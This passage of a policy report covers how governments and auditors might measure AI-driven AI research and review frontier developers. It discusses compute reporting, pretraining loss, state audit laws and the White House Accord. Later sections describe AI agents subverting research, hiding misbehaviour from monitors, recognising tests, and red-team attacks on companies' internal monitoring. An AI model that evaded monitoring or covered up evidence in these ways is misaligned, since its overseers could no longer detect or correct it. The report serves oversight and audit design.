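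Even an accurate score would show only what a model could do. One company might have people run its experiments even though its model could run them alone, while a rival might let a weaker model run them unsupervised.

### Work that no person reviewed

The share of research done without human review addresses this directly, since it describes how a company works. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators ask for that figure. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the bill in late August 2026. It would give new work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

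*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a bill under which CAISI would track how well AI systems research and develop later AI models on their own. CAISI would have to include this ability in its tests of models before deployment. Under its testing agreements with developers, it could also request their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work was completed without human review and how those estimates were made.

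The request for methods may be the most useful part, since a percentage means little without knowing how it was calculated. A company might report the percentage of code changes that were unreviewed, or the percentage of experiments, and the two could differ widely. If CAISI saw several companies' methods, it could propose a common one.

However, CAISI could request figures only from companies that volunteer for its testing. MeriTalk reports that Harrigan's office confirmed this and said the bill would create no new regulatory mandates. This may make the bill easier to pass under a president who rejects new AI rules, but the company with the most worrying figures could decline to take part. The bill also has little time left, because supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

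A mandatory version would still have to define "review". An engineer who clicks "approve" on 40 changes in a morning could formally count as having reviewed them, just like one who reads an agent's code line by line. If unreviewed work brought legal duties, the easiest way to avoid them would be to add an approval button. A measure that counted only unsupervised work could also leave out all of the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads", because a person still supervises it.

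### The 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*

Chan and colleagues, most of them from the research group GovAI, argue that no single metric can track the automation of AI research, so they propose 14. These cover both how much research AI systems do and whether people can still oversee it. Their central idea is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap, for instance by freeing researchers to check more work or by leaving detailed logs. But it can also widen the gap, because agents produce more than people can read, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

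| Type | What the company would measure | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; AI against people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; signs of misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Tests are simpler than real research, and models may recognise them |
| Surveys | Staff estimates of AI use and time saved; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's role |
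| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work, by level of review; attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies may define defects differently, and some attempts go unnoticed |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; distribution of compute; compute's share of research spending; actions that AI may take with and without approval | Figures can move for unrelated reasons, and practice can differ from written rules |

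Several of these would cost companies little. Compute's share of research spending, for example, can be calculated from figures already in the accounts. If a company spends $6 billion of an $8 billion research budget on compute, the share is 75%. The share may rise because agents are replacing staff, but it may also rise because chips became more expensive or the company began a very large training run.

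The metrics work best together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, a regulator should worry more than if either happened alone. Chan and colleagues pick out four metrics for confidential reporting to governments: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of spending.

They also identify two problems that better data collection won't solve. Many of the metrics describe automation after it has happened, so the warning may come late. Progress could depend on one task that only people can do, such as choosing the direction of research. A company might automate almost everything else and see only a modest speed-up, then automate that last task and speed up enormously while its metrics barely changed. A trigger set at, say, 90% automation could therefore take effect long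 before the large speed-up or slightly after it.

The companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that the companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outsiders would have to check the figures, which is easier for some metrics than for others. An auditor can't easily verify a researcher's opinion about time saved, but can compare a compute report with a data centre's records.

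### Quarterly compute reports

California may require AI developers to report their compute use. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four outside experts who worked with state agencies. According to CalMatters, one recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the reports would be quarterly and show how each company divides its compute, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. The state could also cap that share. None of this is law, and legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

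Developers already have much of the data. Chan and colleagues expect them to track compute carefully to control costs and plan capacity, and think the main difficulty is sorting it into categories. Anthropic has done some of this sorting. Ghaffary reports that the company put between 6% and 12% of its compute into safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. But developers will resist publishing a full breakdown because it would show competitors how large they are and what they are prioritizing.

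*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such reports. A company would log every job on its chips, recording each job's owner, chip type, time, code, and data. For research jobs, the log would also identify any agent that started the job. The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, classify the jobs using both AI and human reviewers, and estimate how much capacity stood idle. It would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

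Dean and Larsen's main category is "capabilities" research, meaning any work that makes models more capable, whoever does it. In their invented example of a company that isn't slowing down, this research uses 64% of compute and serving customers uses 19%. With this category, no one has to determine whether a person or an agent ran an experiment, but a report that used it wouldn't answer California's question about AI-run research unless the company also said who started each job.

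Companies could cheat by labelling capabilities work as something else. As a check, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the compute in that pool, 30 independent draws would have about a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9^30). If they used only 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. The auditor would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's description.

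Another loophole is compute that never appears in the logs, such as research on a partner's machines. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. They add in their blog version (Larsen and Dean, 2026) that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any one detail, so the 6% figure is best read as a target for auditors to test.

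The reporting period also matters. A company that gave its agents all its compute for nine days of a 90-day quarter, and none on the other days, could truthfully report a share of 10% for the quarter, but fortnightly figures would show the burst.

### How the definition changes the answer

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in a quarter: 55 to serve customers, 30 to train models and 15 to run experiments. AI agents launch the experiments that use 10 of those 15 units. They also design the training runs, which people then approve and start.

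A narrow definition of AI-run research counts only experiments that agents launch, which gives a share of 10%. A wide definition also counts training runs that agents designed, which gives 10 + 30 = 40%. A cap of 20% would not affect the company under the narrow definition, but under the wide one the same company would have to halve this work or replace it with something else.

A company could easily evade the narrow definition by having employees start the experiments that agents have designed. The share would fall from 10% to zero, although the agents would do the same thinking. The wide definition is harder to evade but harder to apply, because people and agents usually design a training run together. A regulator would have to decide whether a run counts when an agent chose the data mixture and a person chose everything else.

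The share also depends on which total is used. The company uses 45 units for research and development, so the agents' 10 units are 22% of that and would exceed a 20% cap even on the narrow definition. On the wide definition, the share would be 89%. Now suppose the company gains customers and doubles the compute that serves them to 110 units, while its research stays the same. Its total rises to 155 units, so the narrow share of total compute falls from 10% to about 6%, and the wide share falls from 40% to about 26%. A law aimed at research should probably measure the share of research compute, because otherwise growth in customer use will make a company look more cautious than it is.

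Shares also don't show scale, because a company with ten times the compute can run ten times as much automated research at the same percentage. A regulator would want the absolute amount too, which companies will regard as the most sensitive number.

### Pretraining loss as a warning signal

The measures so far all require someone to say which work AI did. Another approach is to track how fast models improve, whatever the cause. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this along with limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

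The proposed measure is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. To calculate the loss, researchers give the model text that they kept out of training, take the logarithm of the probability it assigned to each correct token, average these and reverse the sign:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability of each correct token)

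A lower loss, also called log-perplexity, means better predictions. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the model that scored 0.76.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which would leave little time for a regulator that receives quarterly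 reports.

AI did not necessarily cause the acceleration. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Similarly, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's recent speed-up may be a delayed gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had already seen in 2024. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason for a reviewer to ask questions, but a law that treated it as proof of self-improvement would sometimes be wrong.

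Kaplan replied to Pachocki in a December article, objecting mainly that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, at about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to optimize for scores.

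Scores are also hard to compare between companies. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they depend on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens. Companies can solve this by cooperating. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test, divided the text the same way, and reported a comparable score of 0.819. But under a legal limit, a developer would want a worse score, and could get one by training on less of the kind of text in the test. OpenAI's test uses OpenAI's own code, so a model that was weaker at code and stronger elsewhere would look less advanced than it was.

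Kaplan prefers a combination that includes capability benchmarks run after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, figures on how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the company. This is harder to write into a statute than a single number, but the o3 example is a strong reason not to rely on loss alone.

### Can anyone draw the line?

In a survey of 25 AI researchers, some doubted that anyone can define red lines, the points that AI development must not cross. Defining them would be difficult at the invented company, where automation comes in degrees, people and agents share most tasks, and a definition that makes sense today may not fit anyone's work in a year.

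Defenders of measurement answer that a legal definition doesn't need to match reality exactly. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three conditions for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress, the restriction must still do so when companies relabel or adjust their work to escape it, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on what counts. Treating everything an AI company does as capabilities work would already meet all three, so they start there and make exceptions for work such as safety research. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that use very little compute.

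This answers the claim that no workable line exists, but a crude line could still do harm. If a safety team's experiments count as capabilities work because they also make models more useful, a cap on capabilities work will discourage them too. Westover and Sheffield's line also only separates capabilities work from other work, so a law aimed at research that AI runs would still need a way to determine whether a person or an AI ran it.

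A reporting duty can tolerate much more error than a cap. California could require every developer above a certain level of research spending to report its compute under both a narrow and a wide definition. After seeing a few quarters of data, the state could choose which definition to use for any limit. The objection is that this may take too long. Wiblin thinks full RSI might become possible as early as summer 2027, while a law that California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028.

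## Who may review a developer, and what the annual audit covers

Only Illinois has enacted a law requiring outside review. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no counterpart in California or New York law, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

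California legislators had earlier included an audit clause in SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. They also put an audit clause in a draft of SB 53 but removed it before the final vote.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

The developer chooses the auditor. No official has to approve the choice, and the state keeps no list of acceptable firms. The text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. A small research group could also qualify if it can work to "generally accepted auditing standards".

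Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", though shares in the developer would surely count. It is less clear whether an auditor could also have a contract to help write the developer's safety framework, because the Act has no separate rule against auditing one's own advice. It is also unclear whether free use of models, which METR accepted from OpenAI, is a financial interest. Counting it as one could exclude some of the few groups with the right skills, but not counting it would let a developer be generous to its reviewer without breaking the rule.

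The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbidding copying, and restricting note-taking. The Act mentions materials but not models or staff, so an auditor who wants to test an unreleased model or interview its engineers would have to argue that the audit can't be done properly otherwise. The Act names no official to settle such a dispute quickly. The auditor can describe in the report what information it reviewed, or refuse to sign.

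The auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to write and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports and send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use. It doesn't include the duties to report incidents, register with the state or protect whistleblowers. A company could therefore fail to report a serious incident and still get a clean audit, unless it had promised in its framework to report it.

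One clause in Section 10 could lead the auditor to examine the model as well as the paperwork. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. If a developer claims that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor who takes this clause seriously has to ask what evidence the company had for that claim.

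The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them real authority;
- the names of the audit staff, any conflicts of interest they have and the procedures for managing them;
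- the methods, the kind of information reviewed and the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, under the same rules as for its other published documents. It keeps the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

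Officials can ask to see the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too. Section 10 gives them no right to demand an unredacted one. The drafters evidently expected the state to hold one sometimes, perhaps after a lawsuit, because another clause exempts unredacted copies from public records requests. This is strange, because the state could have kept the full report confidential, as it does with incident reports. Instead, a regulator may read that an auditor found a material deviation but, like a journalist, be unable to see the redacted details.

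A bad report has no automatic consequence. The developer doesn't have to adopt the recommendations, and nobody has to suspend a model. The attorney general can sue a company that broke its own framework and could presumably use the audit as evidence. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, failing to have an audit done also carries the Act's main penalty. A company that feared the findings might pay the fine instead, but it would then have to explain to customers and investors why it had refused an audit.

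The Act also sets a date by which a developer must start hiring auditors, but no deadline for finishing the audits. The duty to have a framework under Illinois law begins on the same day, so an audit commissioned in January 2028 would have almost no period of Illinois compliance to examine. Useful public reports may not appear until 2029.

### What a clean report would show

Suppose a company promises in its framework that before it uses a new model extensively internally, it will run a set of hacking tests and have a senior safety officer approve the results. In March 2028 the company finishes a model, runs the tests, records the approval and starts using the model in thousands of research agents. The auditor checks the dates, test logs and signature, and reports substantial compliance.

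Readers of that report would know that the tests took place before the agents started work, that a named officer could have refused, and that the company hadn't invented the procedure afterwards. Without an audit, they would have only the company's word for all of this.

An audit that checks only whether a company followed its own framework doesn't show whether the company's tests were any good. The company may have run them with weak tools, so that the model scored far below its real ability, or set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. Neither breaks a framework that leaves the choice of tools and thresholds to the company. If the company had promised in its framework to get the best possible performance out of the model, the auditor could have challenged the tests. A stricter promise gives the auditor more to examine, but also the company more ways to fail.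 A careful company that misses one of 50 demanding commitments could receive a worse report than a careless company that keeps all five of its vague ones, so the reports are hard to compare without reading the frameworks too.

The audit also covers only what the framework covers, and the framework can leave out every model below the compute threshold. A company can therefore get a clean report even if no one reviewed the model a customer is using.

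An audit can do better on organisational failures, such as the one at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. When assessing internal controls, an auditor could check whether early warnings reach decision-makers, which wouldn't require new scientific methods. But an annual audit could easily have taken place after the attack.

### How federal rules could replace the audit

The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, once the state agency has designated it as equivalent. The federal rule would have to require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The Act describes those federal audits as covering catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting, although Illinois's own audit does not cover the Act's incident-reporting section.

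Two proposals in the U.S. House of Representatives, neither of them law, suggest some interest in independent review. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on audits by independent verification organisations. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill from July, includes "Independent Evaluation" in its full title.

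### California's two laws on auditors

Unlike Illinois, California regulates AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one, under two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a designation for auditors called independent verification organisation (IVO). California's Government Operations Agency grants it to auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria and application requirements and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, but it doesn't have to designate any IVOs by then.

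An applicant must show its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO can't depend on those companies for operations or management. It can accept payment from them at reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency can decide how demanding to make each of these requirements.

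The agency's procedures must take account of six reasons an IVO could lose its status: falling below appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation, conduct that casts doubt on its integrity or competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters a great deal because an auditor with wide access to several developers would hold information that thieves and foreign governments want.

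Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report must cover the IVO's methods and any changes in its governance or funding, but it doesn't have to include what the IVO found at any developer. The state could therefore learn very little about the companies that IVOs examine.

SB 813 states that it doesn't require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI. A developer may still want an audit for use in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive. That seems about right, because a developer gets some credit for a serious audit and a victim can still show that the audit missed the problem.

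The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill describes a new AI Standards and Safety Commission and audits against both state law and an "advanced safety standard". The final text drops the commission and defines a covered audit to include only the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It also requires the agency to convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

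The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. The requirement covers AI audits under state law generally, so many registered auditors may never work for a frontier developer.

Registration doesn't involve an examination. An auditor supplies its contact details, certifications, the laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure, and pays an annual fee. The state must say prominently that registration isn't an endorsement. Still, AB 1405 has more detailed conflict rules than the Illinois Act:

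- an auditor can't have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- it can't evaluate a system, process or control that it designed, developed or operated for the company;
- its staff can't seek or negotiate a job with the company while they take part in the audit;
- it can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.

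An earlier draft also barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The legislature removed this restriction, so an auditor can now join the company as soon as the audit ends. This is a serious gap because the companies can pay far more than the reviewers can, and an auditor who hopes to be hired has a reason to be lenient.

California's AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to give the company a signed report with the audit's results, suggested remedies and limitations, including any gaps in the access or evidence the auditor received. The Illinois Act doesn't explicitly require disclosure of such gaps. But the California report goes only to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

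Auditors must also keep their supporting documents for ten years. This could cause trouble for a firm that wants to use one audit for both states, since an Illinois developer's security rules may stop the firm from copying or removing those documents. The firm and the developer would need to agree on a secure archive, perhaps at the developer's premises.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. An auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general, but first gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of AB 1405's conflict rules, and the Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

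The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the annual cost of an earlier version of the register at $5 million to $10 million.

### Licensing, and letting the state choose

A licence would test auditors' expertise and bar unlicensed auditors from working, as it does for doctors. SB 813 provides only for the test, while AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors without testing their expertise. The recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026 include licensing auditors and letting the state assign them to developers, but neither has been adopted.

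Having the state assign auditors would change their incentives more than licensing them would. A licensed auditor that relies on a developer to hire it again next year still has a reason to keep that developer happy. An auditor assigned by the state wouldn't lose its next job over a harsh report. But the state would need to know enough to choose well, and could assign a biosecurity specialist to a company whose main problem is agents that break into computers. A developer would also want some right to object, for example if the state sent it an auditor who had just left a rival. As a compromise, the state could offer each developer two or three qualified auditors and limit how many years in a row the developer could keep the same one.

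A legislature could make funding less of an obstacle by collecting audit fees from large developers and paying the auditors itself. Illinois will similarly charge every large developer a share of the state's cost of administering its law.

### The White House Accord

The other main commitment to outside review is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's later statements list SpaceX in place of xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but as the National Law Review explains, it creates no federal requirement, penalty or supervising agency.

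The accord describes four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

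In some ways this is a better design than the Illinois audit. The outside reviewer asks whether the controls work, which is closer to what the public wants to know than whether the company kept its promises. The accord also covers training as well as deployment, and specifically mentions that models may hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An audit on those terms would have had to consider the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack. The board committee makes someone inside the company responsible for following up, whereas the Illinois Act lets the developer publish the report and take no further action.

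The accord leaves out almost everything that would make the outside review credible. It sets no qualifications or independence test for the auditor, prescribes no methods and doesn't require publication. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding. The National Law Review calls these omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement, but also the agreement's main weakness.

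Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, devoted an opinion piece about the deal's "giant loophole" to the question of who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. The question is still a good one, and California's agency may be the first public body that has to answer it.

The companies have since agreed to some deadlines, which the White House published after a meeting on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to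 have them meet by the end of January, according to the statement quoted in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

The auditors have no fixed deadline. They will also start about a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against. Starting early could help if the auditors point out weak standards before the company adopts them. But an auditor that helps write the standards and then checks compliance with them is partly reviewing its own work, which AB 1405 will forbid for covered audits from 2029.

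The accord says it may make sense over time to turn its steps into laws or regulations. If Congress did this and added incident reporting, developers might be able to use the federal rules to satisfy Illinois law. The accord can't serve that purpose now because it has no incident reporting rules and doesn't require audits.

| | Illinois audit | California IVO (SB 813) | California register (AB 1405) | White House Accord |
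|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; applies from January 2028 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | Enacted; register due by January 2029 | Voluntary promise, September 2026 |
| Must a developer use it? | Yes, every year | No | No, but anyone who sells a covered audit must register | Promised, with no penalty |
| Who vets the reviewer? | The developer | The state, for expertise and independence | The state collects information but sets no examination | The developer |
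| Who may pay? | The developer, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | The same | The developer, at a reasonable rate | Not specified |
| What must the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | The agency's criteria | The auditor's registration details | Nothing |

### How deep an audit goes

None of these schemes specifies how much time or access a reviewer must have. An Illinois auditor could issue the same kind of signed report after two weeks of reading documents or six months inside the company.

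Two proposals from outside government would make such differences visible. One is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations, and leaves the choice of tests to the evaluators.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) instead grades audits by how much confidence they justify. It defines four AI assurance levels, each requiring more non-public information and a longer engagement than the last. A level 1 audit covers particular systems over a limited time and with limited access, and is close to the best outside testing that companies already accept. At level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor, which would make it strong enough to support an international treaty. The paper recommends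 level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

METR's two investigations in 2026 took six days at OpenAI and about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data. Both depended on each company's cooperation and the records it supplied, so they fell well short of level 4.

Deception matters because a compliance auditor works mostly from what the company provides. The Illinois Act bans false statements about a company's compliance with its own framework, and the ban isn't limited to public statements, so it seems to cover lies told to an auditor. It would do less about a company that answers every question truthfully but doesn't mention a system the auditor didn't ask about. A law could reduce that risk by requiring the auditor to state the assurance level in the first line of its report, along with the days spent on site and any requests the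 company refused.

### The developer pays the auditor

Critics can argue that company funding biases audits without alleging bribery. An auditor paid a fixed fee, which both states allow, gains nothing this year from reaching a particular result, but may still want to be hired again. The small number of clients strengthens that incentive. Six companies signed the accord, and if one firm audits three of them for equal fees, losing one would cost it a third of its income from those audits.

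Defenders reply that an auditor also has a reputation to protect. Illinois requires a published report with a named lead auditor, and a firm that praised a company a month before a disaster would struggle to find other clients. This gives an honest auditor some support, but it works slowly and depends on outsiders recognizing a bad audit, which they often can't do if the useful pages are redacted. The National Law Review argues that a company-selected auditor can still do a meaningful review, but that its credibility depends on the safeguards around it. The Illinois safeguards are weak. Adding AB 1405's ban on self-review and a limit on how many consecutive years an auditor can review the same company would be easy, though having the state assign auditors would do more.

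Removing payment isn't enough to make a reviewer independent, as METR's unpaid but still cautious report on OpenAI suggests. Reviewers can also depend on a company for access, and a nonprofit whose work is studying frontier models may depend on access even more than on money. A legal duty to admit an auditor reduces this dependence only if the company can't switch to a more agreeable auditor the following year.

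### Qualified auditors are few

An auditor of a frontier developer has to understand how these models behave, how companies train them and how to examine an organisation that may not want to be examined. Many people with the first two skills work for the developers. AB 1405's 12-month rule makes the shortage of auditors slightly worse, since a safety researcher who leaves a company in March can't audit their old work there until the following March. That researcher could audit a competitor immediately, but the competitor may object.

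The accord will test the supply of auditors first, because six companies have promised to hire them in the same few weeks. If all six find one easily, there may be more capacity than critics think, or the companies may have accepted a low standard. Outsiders will not be able to tell which unless they know who the auditors are and what they have agreed to do.

The shortage is a stronger argument against some kinds of review than others. Checking that a safety test happened before a model went into wide internal use takes ordinary audit skills and some technical help, while judging whether the test would have caught a dangerous model takes rare expertise. Illinois mostly requires the first kind of review, lets firms contract specialists for the rest, and gave everyone about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. A mandate may also increase the supply of qualified reviewers,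 because people are more likely to train for a job that the law guarantees will exist.

Suddenly requiring deep reviews of every developer could do harm. Firms would hire whoever was available, and the public would see many confident reports based on little evidence. Lawmakers could start with compliance audits for all large developers and reserve deeper reviews for the few most advanced. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar with their first two levels.

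### Methods lag behind the systems

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but no such standards exist for much of what a frontier auditor would examine. AB 1405 allows for this gap by requiring auditors to use widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". SB 813's working groups are supposed to help identify suitable standards, and the agency must keep revising its criteria as the technology changes.

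Annual audits can also become outdated quickly, because a developer may release several models and change its internal tools many times between them. By the time a report appears, the company may have retired the model it describes, and tests that worked on that model may not work on its replacement.

The usual answer is to audit the developer's process. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls, and to let outsiders test them, may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. A question such as "who can stop this model, and have they ever done it?" will still make sense in 2030. But if nobody has a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding what it can do, even a well-run process will rely on an unreliable test, and the auditor will confirm only that the test was run on schedule.

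An auditor who can't assess something should say so. AB 1405's requirement to list what an audit couldn't assess may be its most valuable provision, and Illinois could copy it without waiting for better science. If three auditors in a row reported that they had no dependable way to test a developer's main safety claim, the legislature would learn something important, even if all three found substantial compliance.

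## Reviewing AI research that is done by AI

When AI agents do the research, much can go wrong before there is a finished model to test. An agent might misreport an experiment, a researcher might approve a training change without understanding it, or the company might start using a new model internally with faulty monitoring. To catch these problems, a reviewer has to examine the research process, including the agents' records and the people who accept their work.

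Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the saved version about to be released, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A misaligned model could do serious damage during internal use, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

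### METR's two-part assessment

On 14 October 2026, METR published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that developers lose control of frontier AI. It describes an alignment assessment in which reviewers first survey the misbehaviour a company has on record, then test whether that record understates the risk.

Companies already hold much of the material for the survey. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks how often its systems flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and uses the results to investigate problems and decide whether to continue or change the training. A reviewer could ask whether a kind of misbehaviour became more common from one checkpoint to the next, and what the staff did about it. At OpenAI, a reviewer who asked this might have found the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

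The second part is harder because a record contains only what a person or monitor detected. Suppose reviewers hide 100 staged cases of misbehaviour among ordinary transcripts and the company's monitors flag 80. If the company has 40 real incidents on record, a simple estimate of the true number is 40 / 0.8 = 50. This assumes that real incidents are as easy to detect as staged ones. Misbehaviour that an agent is trying to hide will be harder to detect, so the true number could be well above 50.

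METR's *Updates* page describes two exercises in which its staff looked for such gaps by spending three weeks attacking a company's internal monitoring. The first was at Anthropic in March 2026, and the second, with a colleague from Redwood Research, was at OpenAI in October. They found new vulnerabilities both times. METR also warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as their most sensitive security systems.

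For the full assessment, METR asks for internal transcripts, model checkpoints and enough computing capacity to process about 400 million input tokens a minute. It would take more than a million people, reading at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute, to keep up with that. AI models will therefore have to do nearly all the reading, and the reviewers will depend on them to pick out what a person should see. Reviewers can also use the planted cases to measure what their own AI readers miss.

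### The pilot at Anthropic

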